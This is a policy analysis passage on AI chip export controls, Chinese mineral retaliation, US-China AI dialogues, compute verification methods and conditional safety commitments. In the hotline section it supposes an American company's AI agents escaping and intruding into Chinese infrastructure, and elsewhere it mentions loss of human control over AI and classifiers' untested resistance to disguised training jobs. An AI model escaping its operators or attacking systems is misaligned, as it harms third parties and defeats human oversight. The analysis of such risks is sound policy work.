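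Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports can do more visible damage. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for about a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare-earth magnets. Supplies to America may not have recovered under the truce. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets between January and August 2026, but only 9.6 percent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, an article on a German investment website. UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* reports a think tank's claim that Chinese rare-earth exports to America fell by 75 percent in the year after the Busan meeting.

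Both figures are second-hand, and neither measures financial loss. A fall in exports could mean that Beijing is holding back licences or American buyers have found other suppliers. Bessent blames Beijing, and in a call on 6 November he demanded that it honour the Busan terms. But American buyers also have reasons to switch suppliers. From January 2027, US defence contractors will be barred from buying magnets made in China, so some of the lost trade is probably permanent.

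The benefits of chip controls are measured in different units from the losses caused by retaliation. In the worked example of net denial, ending all rentals would lengthen America's lead by one to four months. There is no agreed value for a month's lead, so $3.4 billion or a week of car production can't meaningfully be subtracted from it. Retaliation also affects different people, since many of the companies that need antimony or magnets have nothing to do with AI.

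A government can still compare what the next measure adds with what it puts at risk. Tighter rental rules add modestly to existing controls, but they could trigger the same mineral ban as a much larger measure. So a government might reasonably support chip controls in general but reject a small tightening of them. The ban on supplying the American military shouldn't count against that tightening, because it has stayed in force throughout the truce and Washington would face it either way.

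### Allies and third countries

An American control on chipmaking machines would achieve much less if Dutch and Japanese companies filled the orders. Both governments joined the American effort, but the delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July 2023, nine months after the first American controls, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of ASML's machines two months later. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, although the company was also filling old orders.

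Joining an export control can expose an ally to retaliation. Three days after the Dutch government published its rule, Beijing announced that gallium and germanium exports to any country would require a licence. A small ally may therefore suffer for a policy that Washington designed, which gives it a reason to want a say in the next one.

The five countries that the November rule singled out for chip licences, including Singapore and Malaysia, had less choice. Together they have about 5.5 gigawatts of operating data centres, or 7 to 9 percent of the world's capacity, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He says lenders are also reluctant to finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*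 reports that some Malaysian deals had stalled even before the rule.

The exemption for companies with American headquarters makes the burden uneven. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, the economist Ramkishen Rajan points out that two companies in the same Singapore building could face quite different rules. Malaysia has agreed to supply 8.4 gigawatts of power to data centres, only about 30 percent of it for projects linked to American companies. The exemption makes sense if Washington trusts American companies more, but it also lets them take business from local rivals. Governments in the region could reasonably suspect that commercial advantage was part of its purpose.

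The immediate damage may be limited. One analyst expects "a slowdown, not a halt", and the Singaporean companies Singtel and Keppel expect little effect on their businesses. Singapore's government has responded cautiously, saying it is studying the rule and discussing how its companies can keep "trusted access" to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

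Washington also needs these governments to help catch smugglers. Singapore is investigating suspected chip diversion, but its home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the US government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or it may downgrade those countries' export-control status. Such penalties could make a reluctant government enforce the rules, but they could also make it less willing to share information.

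For now, countries that resent the rule have few other places to buy chips, because Huawei can't yet meet demand even in China. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have suspended some shipments to Chinese customers since the rule came out, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. This compliance may not last. If Chinese chips become plentiful in the 2030s, a Malaysian company that now waits for an American licence could buy from Huawei instead.

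### Restricting the models themselves

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

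Unlike a control on chip sales, a control on models used over the internet can take effect within days and leave the customer with nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this matters for national security because the best models are becoming useful for defending computer networks. A hospital system or power company that relies on an American model could lose part of its defences if the US government restricted access. They conclude that other countries have a strong reason to develop their own AI capability.

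Their article also explains why most countries can't do this fully. The cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such systems. If a country matched the leaders' spending this year and then kept its budget fixed, after three years it would be spending between an eighth and a forty-third of what they spend.

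Countries can more realistically aim to run models on their own computers, negotiate guarantees of access and share facilities with their neighbours. Those that run their own models usually use open-weight ones, since no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country already has. Chinese companies now make many of the best open-weight models, so an American restriction meant to protect national security could lead allies to adopt Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on these models also carries political risks.

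The June episode is good evidence that allies can lose access, but weaker evidence that Washington would deliberately abandon them, since Americans also lost the models because of how Anthropic had to comply. The article, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, doesn't show that allies have changed their spending in response. It also acknowledges that basic security failures still cause most successful intrusions, so losing the best model is not yet a disaster. But as with minerals, one cutoff can permanently raise a customer's estimate of the risk of another, and Washington may find it hard to persuade allies that a future licence system will treat them better.

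### Threats of sabotage

Retaliation could go far beyond trade. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which fears a rival's dominance may threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects, first through spying and cyberattacks and ultimately by striking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could stop any state from making a bid for sole control of superintelligence. The main objection is that nobody can see clearly when such a bid begins. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one, and important progress may come from better methods that satellites can't detect. A state might therefore act too late, or start a war over a false alarm. Because sabotage risks war and might not delay the rival for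 long, the threat is hard to believe until the state thinks it is about to lose everything. Chip controls could make a state that is behind reach that point sooner by convincing it that it can't catch up.

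## Coordinated approaches compared with acting alone

A state that fears losing an AI race can also try to negotiate a limit on it. If everyone slows down together, nobody falls behind, which removes the main drawback of acting alone. In Gan's model of three laboratories, restraint by one laboratory achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. But an agreement takes time to negotiate, and a partner can cheat, leave or refuse to join.

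### Four forms of coordination

In a voluntary industry accord, companies promise to follow the same practices. In an allied supply-side regime, the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines apply the same export controls. A bilateral agreement would bind the United States and China, and a broad treaty would bind every country able to develop or host advanced AI. The table's entries are rough judgements that can change with the design of a measure.

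| | Risk covered | Time to take effect | Ability to detect cheating | Cost of a holdout | If it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Domestic developers' systems, or a rival's compute | Days for some export controls, a year or more for many laws | Good at home, poor abroad | High if the rival races | The state can reverse course but may not regain lost ground |
| Voluntary industry accord | Whatever the companies promise | Almost immediate | Depends on what auditors may see | High, since one fast laboratory puts pressure on the rest | National law stays as it was |
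| Allied supply-side regime | The rival's compute, but not the members' own haste | About a year | Fair for sales, poor for resale | High if the holdout makes something essential | The rival can stock up quickly |
| Bilateral agreement | Most advanced development | Months for a hotline, years for verified limits | Fair for large data centres, poor for what they run | Low at first, higher as other countries catch up | One side may have gained a secret lead |
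| Broad treaty | Nearly all advanced development | Years or decades | Potentially the best, but slow to build | Depends on the holdout's access to chips | Members keep any chips they received for joining |

Six American companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary industry accord, on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so a signatory could pass every audit and still cut its testing short because a competitor was about to launch. An accord like this can start at once and would do little harm if it failed, but it doesn't assure a company that its competitors will slow down.

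An allied supply-side regime needs few members because so few companies make the essential products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This concentration also means that a holdout such as the Netherlands would do more damage to the regime. An allied regime can give its members time to be careful, but it doesn't require them to use the time that way.

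The United States and China control most of the computing power for advanced systems, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger at first. Developers could still escape its limits by moving to a third country. A broad treaty could prevent this, but each additional member makes a treaty harder to negotiate.

### What inspectors would need to know

To check that a country is keeping to a limit on AI development, inspectors would need to know about its chips, training runs and models. They would have to establish how many chips it has, where they are and who uses them, and rule out a large undeclared stock. Registering new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, and smuggling makes them harder to find because export records list smuggled chips in the wrong country.

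Inspectors would mainly need to know the total computation used in a training run. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100 chips can perform that many operations in about 29 days, while 760 would need more than ten years. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large clusters. But a developer could split a training run among several sites, or use distillation to get a capable model with much less computation.

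Models are the hardest to check because inspectors would have to find out what a model can do, whether the version in use is the one they tested, and who holds copies of its weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes limiting computation instead and using tests to set the limit.

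Belfield expects the computation threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better methods reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years. A government that wants to spare smaller companies should probably raise the threshold, while one that wants to prevent a particular capability has to lower it, which means regulating more developers.

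### Which methods work today

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of chips. The ratings run from methods that governments could use now to speculative ones. Five of the monitoring methods show how much readiness varies:

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Chip types, hours of use and network traffic | Usable now | Leaves out privately owned data centres |
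| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on customers | Who rents the computing power | Near-term | A customer can split its work among providers |
| Power and heat monitoring | Whether a large data centre exists | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
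| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include on-chip counters, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and hardware that enforces limits. Today's methods could help inspectors find a large secret data centre but couldn't reliably show what a declared one was doing.

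Even an accurate method of detecting secret AI training can produce mostly false alarms. Some classifiers of computing jobs have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are secret training runs, and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both secret and innocent jobs. It catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 innocent jobs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as from the building or its records, before accusing anyone.

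Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. In one proposed design, 10,000 small security blocks would each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design would put a single monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Adapting the counters that H100s already have would be cheapest, but operators can access those through the chip's built-in software, so they are unsuitable for checking a hostile state.

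Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, provided tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a similar standard. This standard makes the engineering easier, but inspectors still have to visit and examine the chips.

On-chip counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to fit to enough chips, so they would be ready in about five and a half to eight years. In Gan's two-country model, a leader that stops completely stays ahead of a racing follower for only twelve months. An agreement in the next year or two would have to rely on existing methods, even if countries began developing better ones immediately. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated during that time, which would make new hardware requirements harder to impose.

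Al Ramiah and colleagues are more confident that credible methods exist. They want a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine restrictions built into chips, records of every chip's movements, and limits on production and sales. But they acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and don't assume governments are willing to act. Their proposal is more useful as a list of what a verified halt would require than as evidence that countries could start one now.

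### Chips as a reward for membership

Belfield proposes four institutions, three of which could turn export controls into an international regime:

- National regulators would require developers to report large training runs in advance and eventually, perhaps, to wait for approval. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check countries' safeguards. It would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI.
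- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. It would start with a register of chips and later add random audits.
- A joint project between the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

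Current American controls depend mainly on the buyer and the chip's power, so China doesn't get more chips by regulating its developers more strictly, as it could under Belfield's system. In the earlier example of net denial, the controls withheld 20 units of compute from China, so membership could offer it at most those 20 units. Selling China 5 more units of H200s without conditions would give away a quarter of that reward.

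Belfield's plan would reward treaty members with a right to buy chips, but Beijing may not want that reward, since it kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. A treaty might appeal to Beijing more, because it would give members a more secure right to buy than the H200 licences, which Washington could cancel at any time. That right will lose value as Huawei makes more and better chips, so the plan has a better chance while China is still short of compute.

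Rewarding China with chips for joining an agreement could also make the agreement's collapse more dangerous, because the extra compute would help a follower catch up sooner with a leader that had halted development. China could join, collect its chips and leave in a stronger position. Delivering the chips gradually, or renting out computing power that the provider could cut off, would limit this risk but make membership less attractive.

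Belfield accepts that building these institutions may take decades, as the nuclear regime did. The plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring huge amounts of compute. If better methods let small clusters train dangerous models, controlling access to chips would achieve much less.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks have mostly dealt with communication. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Chip controls weren't part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Washington was therefore not making the offer Belfield suggests, which is access to chips in return for restraint.

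Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later described talks held during that round of trade negotiations as the two countries' first AI dialogue. During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. They planned another round for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

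A hotline between the US and China could reduce the risk that either country mistakes an accident for an attack and responds to it as one. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who says the agreement's value depends on how it defines an "incident" and who answers at each end. A hotline wouldn't require either country to train its models more carefully.

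After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, American officials described more ambitious results than the Chinese account did. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

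The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's Foreign Ministry mentioned human control but no particular limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

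The military understanding extends one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers all major military operations. Both concern how militaries use AI, so neither would stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN reported that they had scheduled the next dialogue for 27 November, but no public account of that session had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

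Both governments promised to cooperate on AI despite the new American remote-access rule, so chip controls don't automatically end talks about safety. But talking requires little of either side, so the promise is weak evidence that they could agree on binding limits while the dispute over chips continues. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks any AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

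Some people, including Nur Laiq in *Want AI Regulation?*, want an international agreement to come before domestic rules. Laiq compares the present competition to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories raced to make the bombs. An agreement with China would weaken the claim that American rules only help Beijing. But if Chan is right, waiting for one would delay low-burden rules, such as requirements to test models, that are probably worth adopting anyway.

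### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The case for negotiating is stronger if racing is likely to make a country less safe even when its rival races too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers: America could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. Katzke and Futerman (2024) and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) also argued against racing.

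A race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI could give leaders less time to decide, and a weaker state might let AI control nuclear launches because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win. If a country expected its rival's AI to find its nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, it might attack while it still could. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear state. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous.

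These dangers are mainly reasons to negotiate, but the argument for stopping alone becomes much stronger if American racing causes China to race. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't yet determined to reach superintelligence first and that America should avoid provoking it into a race.

Rendall and colleagues recommend both unilateral and cooperative work on safety. Their argument is less favourable to chip controls, which might provoke China, although the extra time the controls give America could offset that danger.

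### When an unverified agreement is worse than none

A common reply, close to Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, is that an agreement nobody can verify is worse than none, because countries that comply slow down and fall behind those that cheat. Whether this is right depends on how likely cheating is and how far behind a compliant country would fall.

The model from Roussel and colleagues can give rough payoffs for two possible agreements. One requires both states to develop AI slowly with every precaution, and the other requires both to halt completely. Suppose neither state is ahead, the cost of catastrophe is 1.8, and defeat is as bad as victory is good, so *W* is 2. The other values are the same as in the earlier examples. Under either agreement, each state gets 0 if both comply and −0.27 if both race.

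| | Slow, careful development | Complete halt |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an honest state if its rival cheats | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Payoff to a state that cheats an honest rival | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Chance of cheating above which no agreement is better | 61% | 24% |
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | 21% | 68% |

The third row comes from comparing the agreement with an open race. For example, an honest state under a halt expects −1.12 multiplied by the chance that its rival cheats, which is worse than the −0.27 it expects from an open race once that chance passes 24 percent. The last row assumes that both states return to a level race if one catches the other cheating, so the cheat would get −0.27 instead of its gain.

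On these numbers, the sceptics' case is much stronger against a halt than against an agreement to be careful. If a rival cheats, a country that is developing AI slowly can still win, but one that has stopped can't. An agreement to be careful can therefore be worth having even if inspectors would miss most violations. A halt needs far better verification, but it is easier to check in one respect, because any large training run would break it. Under an agreement to be careful, inspectors would have to judge whether a permitted run had enough precautions.

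Inspectors also have to detect secret projects early. If they discover one after eleven months, an honest leader in Gan's country model has almost lost its lead, and a follower with as much compute as the leader would have overtaken it long before. American employees and journalists might be able to reveal a secret project more easily than their Chinese counterparts, so an agreement without inspections would probably constrain America more.

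Frequent monitoring can create the opposite problem. If the chance of a false alarm were 5 percent each month, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46 percent. An agreement that ended at the first alarm could easily collapse even if both countries had complied. Inspectors would need time to investigate, and the two governments would need a reliable way to talk in the meantime. The communication channel agreed in September could be used for this.

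## Combining, conditioning and revising measures

A government that can't yet get an agreement can still combine measures it adopts alone. One popular proposal is to widen the lead with export controls and then use some of that lead time for safety work. A government can also write a measure so that it tightens, loosens or ends depending on what the rival does.

### Widening the lead in order to spend it

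The best-known version of the proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive asks companies to slow down enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backs restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and distillation, so that China can't overtake in the meantime.

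Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the American lead of roughly four to eight months. If China loses half a month for every month that America loses, a twelve-month slowdown would use up a six-month lead. The proposal therefore needs either controls that greatly extend the lead or Chinese cooperation.

A wider lead also changes what each side wants to do. The table applies the threshold formulas from Roussel and colleagues' model to more lead sizes, using the same values as before (a winner's advantage of 1, a 15 percent risk from racing and an uncertainty of 0.2).

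| Lead | Cost of catastrophe above which the frontrunner pauses alone | Cost above which the laggard joins a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| 0.4 | −0.25 | 2.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.70 | 2.35 |

As the lead grows, the frontrunner becomes more willing to pause alone, but the laggard becomes less willing to join. A larger lead can therefore leave the frontrunner worse off. Suppose both states put the harm from catastrophe at 1.8. With a lead of 0.2, both pause, there is no catastrophe and the frontrunner's payoff is 0.73. If controls widen the lead to 0.4, the frontrunner still pauses but the laggard races. The chance of catastrophe rises to 3.3 percent, and the frontrunner's payoff falls slightly, to 0.72. By these formulas, any lead between about 0.27 and 0.48 is worse for the frontrunner than a lead of 0.27. A much larger lead is better again,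 because the laggard then has little chance of winning.

The laggard's threshold never rises above 2.52 at this level of uncertainty, so if China thought a catastrophe was three times as bad as victory is good, it would join a pause however far behind it was, and the trade-off would disappear.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses the same model to criticise Amodei. It calls his essay "a Subversion document", after the situation in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, and argues that this situation ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, "not when its chip supply falls". This is right if controls only widen the lead, but they could also reduce how much ground the laggard gains by racing, since a hurried project needs chips too. If racing gained the laggard half as much, its threshold at a lead of 0.4 would fall from 2.10 to 0.84, and it would join the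 pause at a cost of 1.8. Controls that would stop a late sprint are therefore more useful for getting China to join a pause than controls that only keep it a few months further back.

### Trust and leverage

Export controls can also affect whether China believes an American offer is sincere. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the controls have delayed China's development of very powerful AI but won't prevent it. They warn that if Beijing comes to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it could cut corners on safety, combine its developers into one national champion or even go to war. They want Washington to keep competing while reassuring Beijing that it doesn't intend to destabilise China's government.

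The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that the worry is justified. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A state newspaper might have said that about any American proposal, but the chip restrictions made the charge easy to make.

On the other hand, a country that has imposed controls can offer to relax them in a negotiation, as in Belfield's plan to reward treaty members with chips. But Washington can't use the same chips both to bargain and to keep a lasting lead. If it intends to deny them permanently, Beijing would gain no chips by making concessions, and if it is willing to sell them, the lead that the controls protect is temporary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) takes the first approach, proposing to coordinate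 with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under this plan, China's reason to cooperate would have to be its own fear of the technology.

### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

Four years of chip controls have presumably left America further ahead in AI than it would otherwise have been, but the US government has passed no law that makes American developers use the extra time for safety. President Trump has said that America is ahead and has used that as a reason to keep going, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

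Anthropic says it has voluntarily delayed its own models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, said it likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In November it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said this delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

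This is the best evidence that a leader will use a lead for safety, but it is limited. Outsiders never saw the original training date, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches finds it believable that Anthropic moved something, because the company's prospectus mentioned a similar delay and false statements there carry legal risk. The lead was also mostly over other American companies, and export controls did not create it.

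Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that about six more generations of models remain before the critical point. Six waits add up to twelve weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model doubles the speed of research and the previous one raises it by half, a 14-day wait delays progress by three and a half days, or three weeks over six generations.

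### Commitments with conditions

A conditional commitment is a measure whose own terms make its strictness or duration depend on what others do. Even activists who want to stop AI development usually attach a condition. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI as saying it mainly wants an international pause, under a treaty that China also signs.

A matching clause keeps a rule in force, or makes it stricter, if the rival adopts something equivalent. A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless the government renews it. The two work well together for safety rules. In the first invented example, the home state loses 0.5 points when it acts alone and gains 3 points when the rival matches. If those are yearly figures over seven years, and the rival either matches after two years or never does, a permanent rule is worth adopting only if the chance of matching is above 20 percent.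 If the rule expires after two years without a match, the required chance falls to about 7 percent, because the home state loses only 1 point instead of 3.5 when the rival never matches.

The deadline also serves as the threat of repeal that, in that example, makes it better for the rival to match the rule. The threat is believable because the home state saves half a point a year by repealing a rule the rival hasn't matched.

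Sunset clauses work differently for export controls because the rival wants the control to end, so a fixed end date rewards it for waiting. China's suspension of its metals ban avoids this problem because the ban returns if nobody acts. Washington could similarly suspend a chip control for six months at a time and let it return automatically unless inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its commitments.

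A third kind of condition depends on the rival's capability. For example, a limit on training could lapse if China came within five months of the United States. The measurements are hardly good enough for this. In July 2026 CAISI's results put the same Chinese model about six months behind overall but four months behind on hacking, so whether the limit lapsed would have depended on which tests counted. It would help to use the same tests each time, require two readings in a row before changing anything, and suspend the limit when the gap fell below four months but restore it only when the gap rose above six. Even then, American developers who disliked the limit would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, and China could hide its best model to keep the limit in place.

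Conditions can also be too demanding. Anthropic earlier promised to slow down if every rival did too, which Tech Trenches describes as "a pledge that never has to be kept". If five rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of joining, all five would join only 33 percent of the time. A condition that covers only the two closest rivals would be met 64 percent of the time.

### Osgood's small steps and Nordhaus's clubs

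The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other side does, the next step is larger. If the other side exploits the concession, the first side responds firmly and then tries again. Each step must be small enough that the side taking it can still defend itself.

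In June 1963 President Kennedy made a conditional commitment that America would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. The Soviet Union responded warmly, and on 5 August the two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni read the episode as support for Osgood's method. But the American and Soviet governments had been negotiating over tests for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both only months earlier. The treaty also left out underground tests, which, as The New Indian Express points out, other countries couldn't detect from a distance.

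The method failed in 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests and invited America to do the same. America kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987. The method worked again in 1991, when President Bush announced that he would withdraw most of the short-range nuclear weapons America had deployed abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. In laboratory games that the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed in 1978, people generally cooperated more after announced and consistent concessions. But the stakes in those games were tiny, and three Cold War cases can't show how often the method works.

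For AI, a first step should be useful even if China ignores it. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software. That would protect both countries without reducing America's lead, but it would reveal little about whether China would match a step that required real sacrifice.

Countries that cut emissions bear the cost while everyone enjoys the benefit, so each has a reason to let the others do it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all goods from countries outside it. In his simulation of 15 regions, without a penalty for staying out, regions made only the small cuts that each would choose for itself. A small tariff was enough to create a large and stable club at a moderate carbon price, but high carbon prices were much harder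 to sustain.

This result comes from a model, and no government has built the full club. The EU's carbon charge on certain imports, which began to apply in 2026, is only a partial test. It subtracts any carbon price the exporter paid at home, so other governments can keep the money by adopting their own carbon price. But it doesn't penalise countries that stay out with a tax on all their goods.

Belfield's chip agreement is a club in this sense, and the penalty is losing access to chips. Nordhaus's result suggests that such a club could sustain inexpensive obligations such as testing and audits, but that a halt would be hard to sustain. The penalty will also weaken as Huawei makes more chips, whereas a tariff doesn't weaken in the same way.

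### Two companies

Companies have already tried matching and conditional promises. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match the commitment.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Two anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions.

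On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic therefore seems to have largely kept its promise to METR, though it told Reuters it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it hadn't worked with before.

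OpenAI has kept only part of its promise. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months and "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and withhold some information. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of the original idea. Apollo can at least tell the public how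 the restrictions limited its work.

Matching the practice took two months, compared with hours for the pledge. A matching clause should therefore specify what counts as a match (here, which systems evaluators can see, for how long and who approves their reports) and appoint someone other than the rival to judge it.

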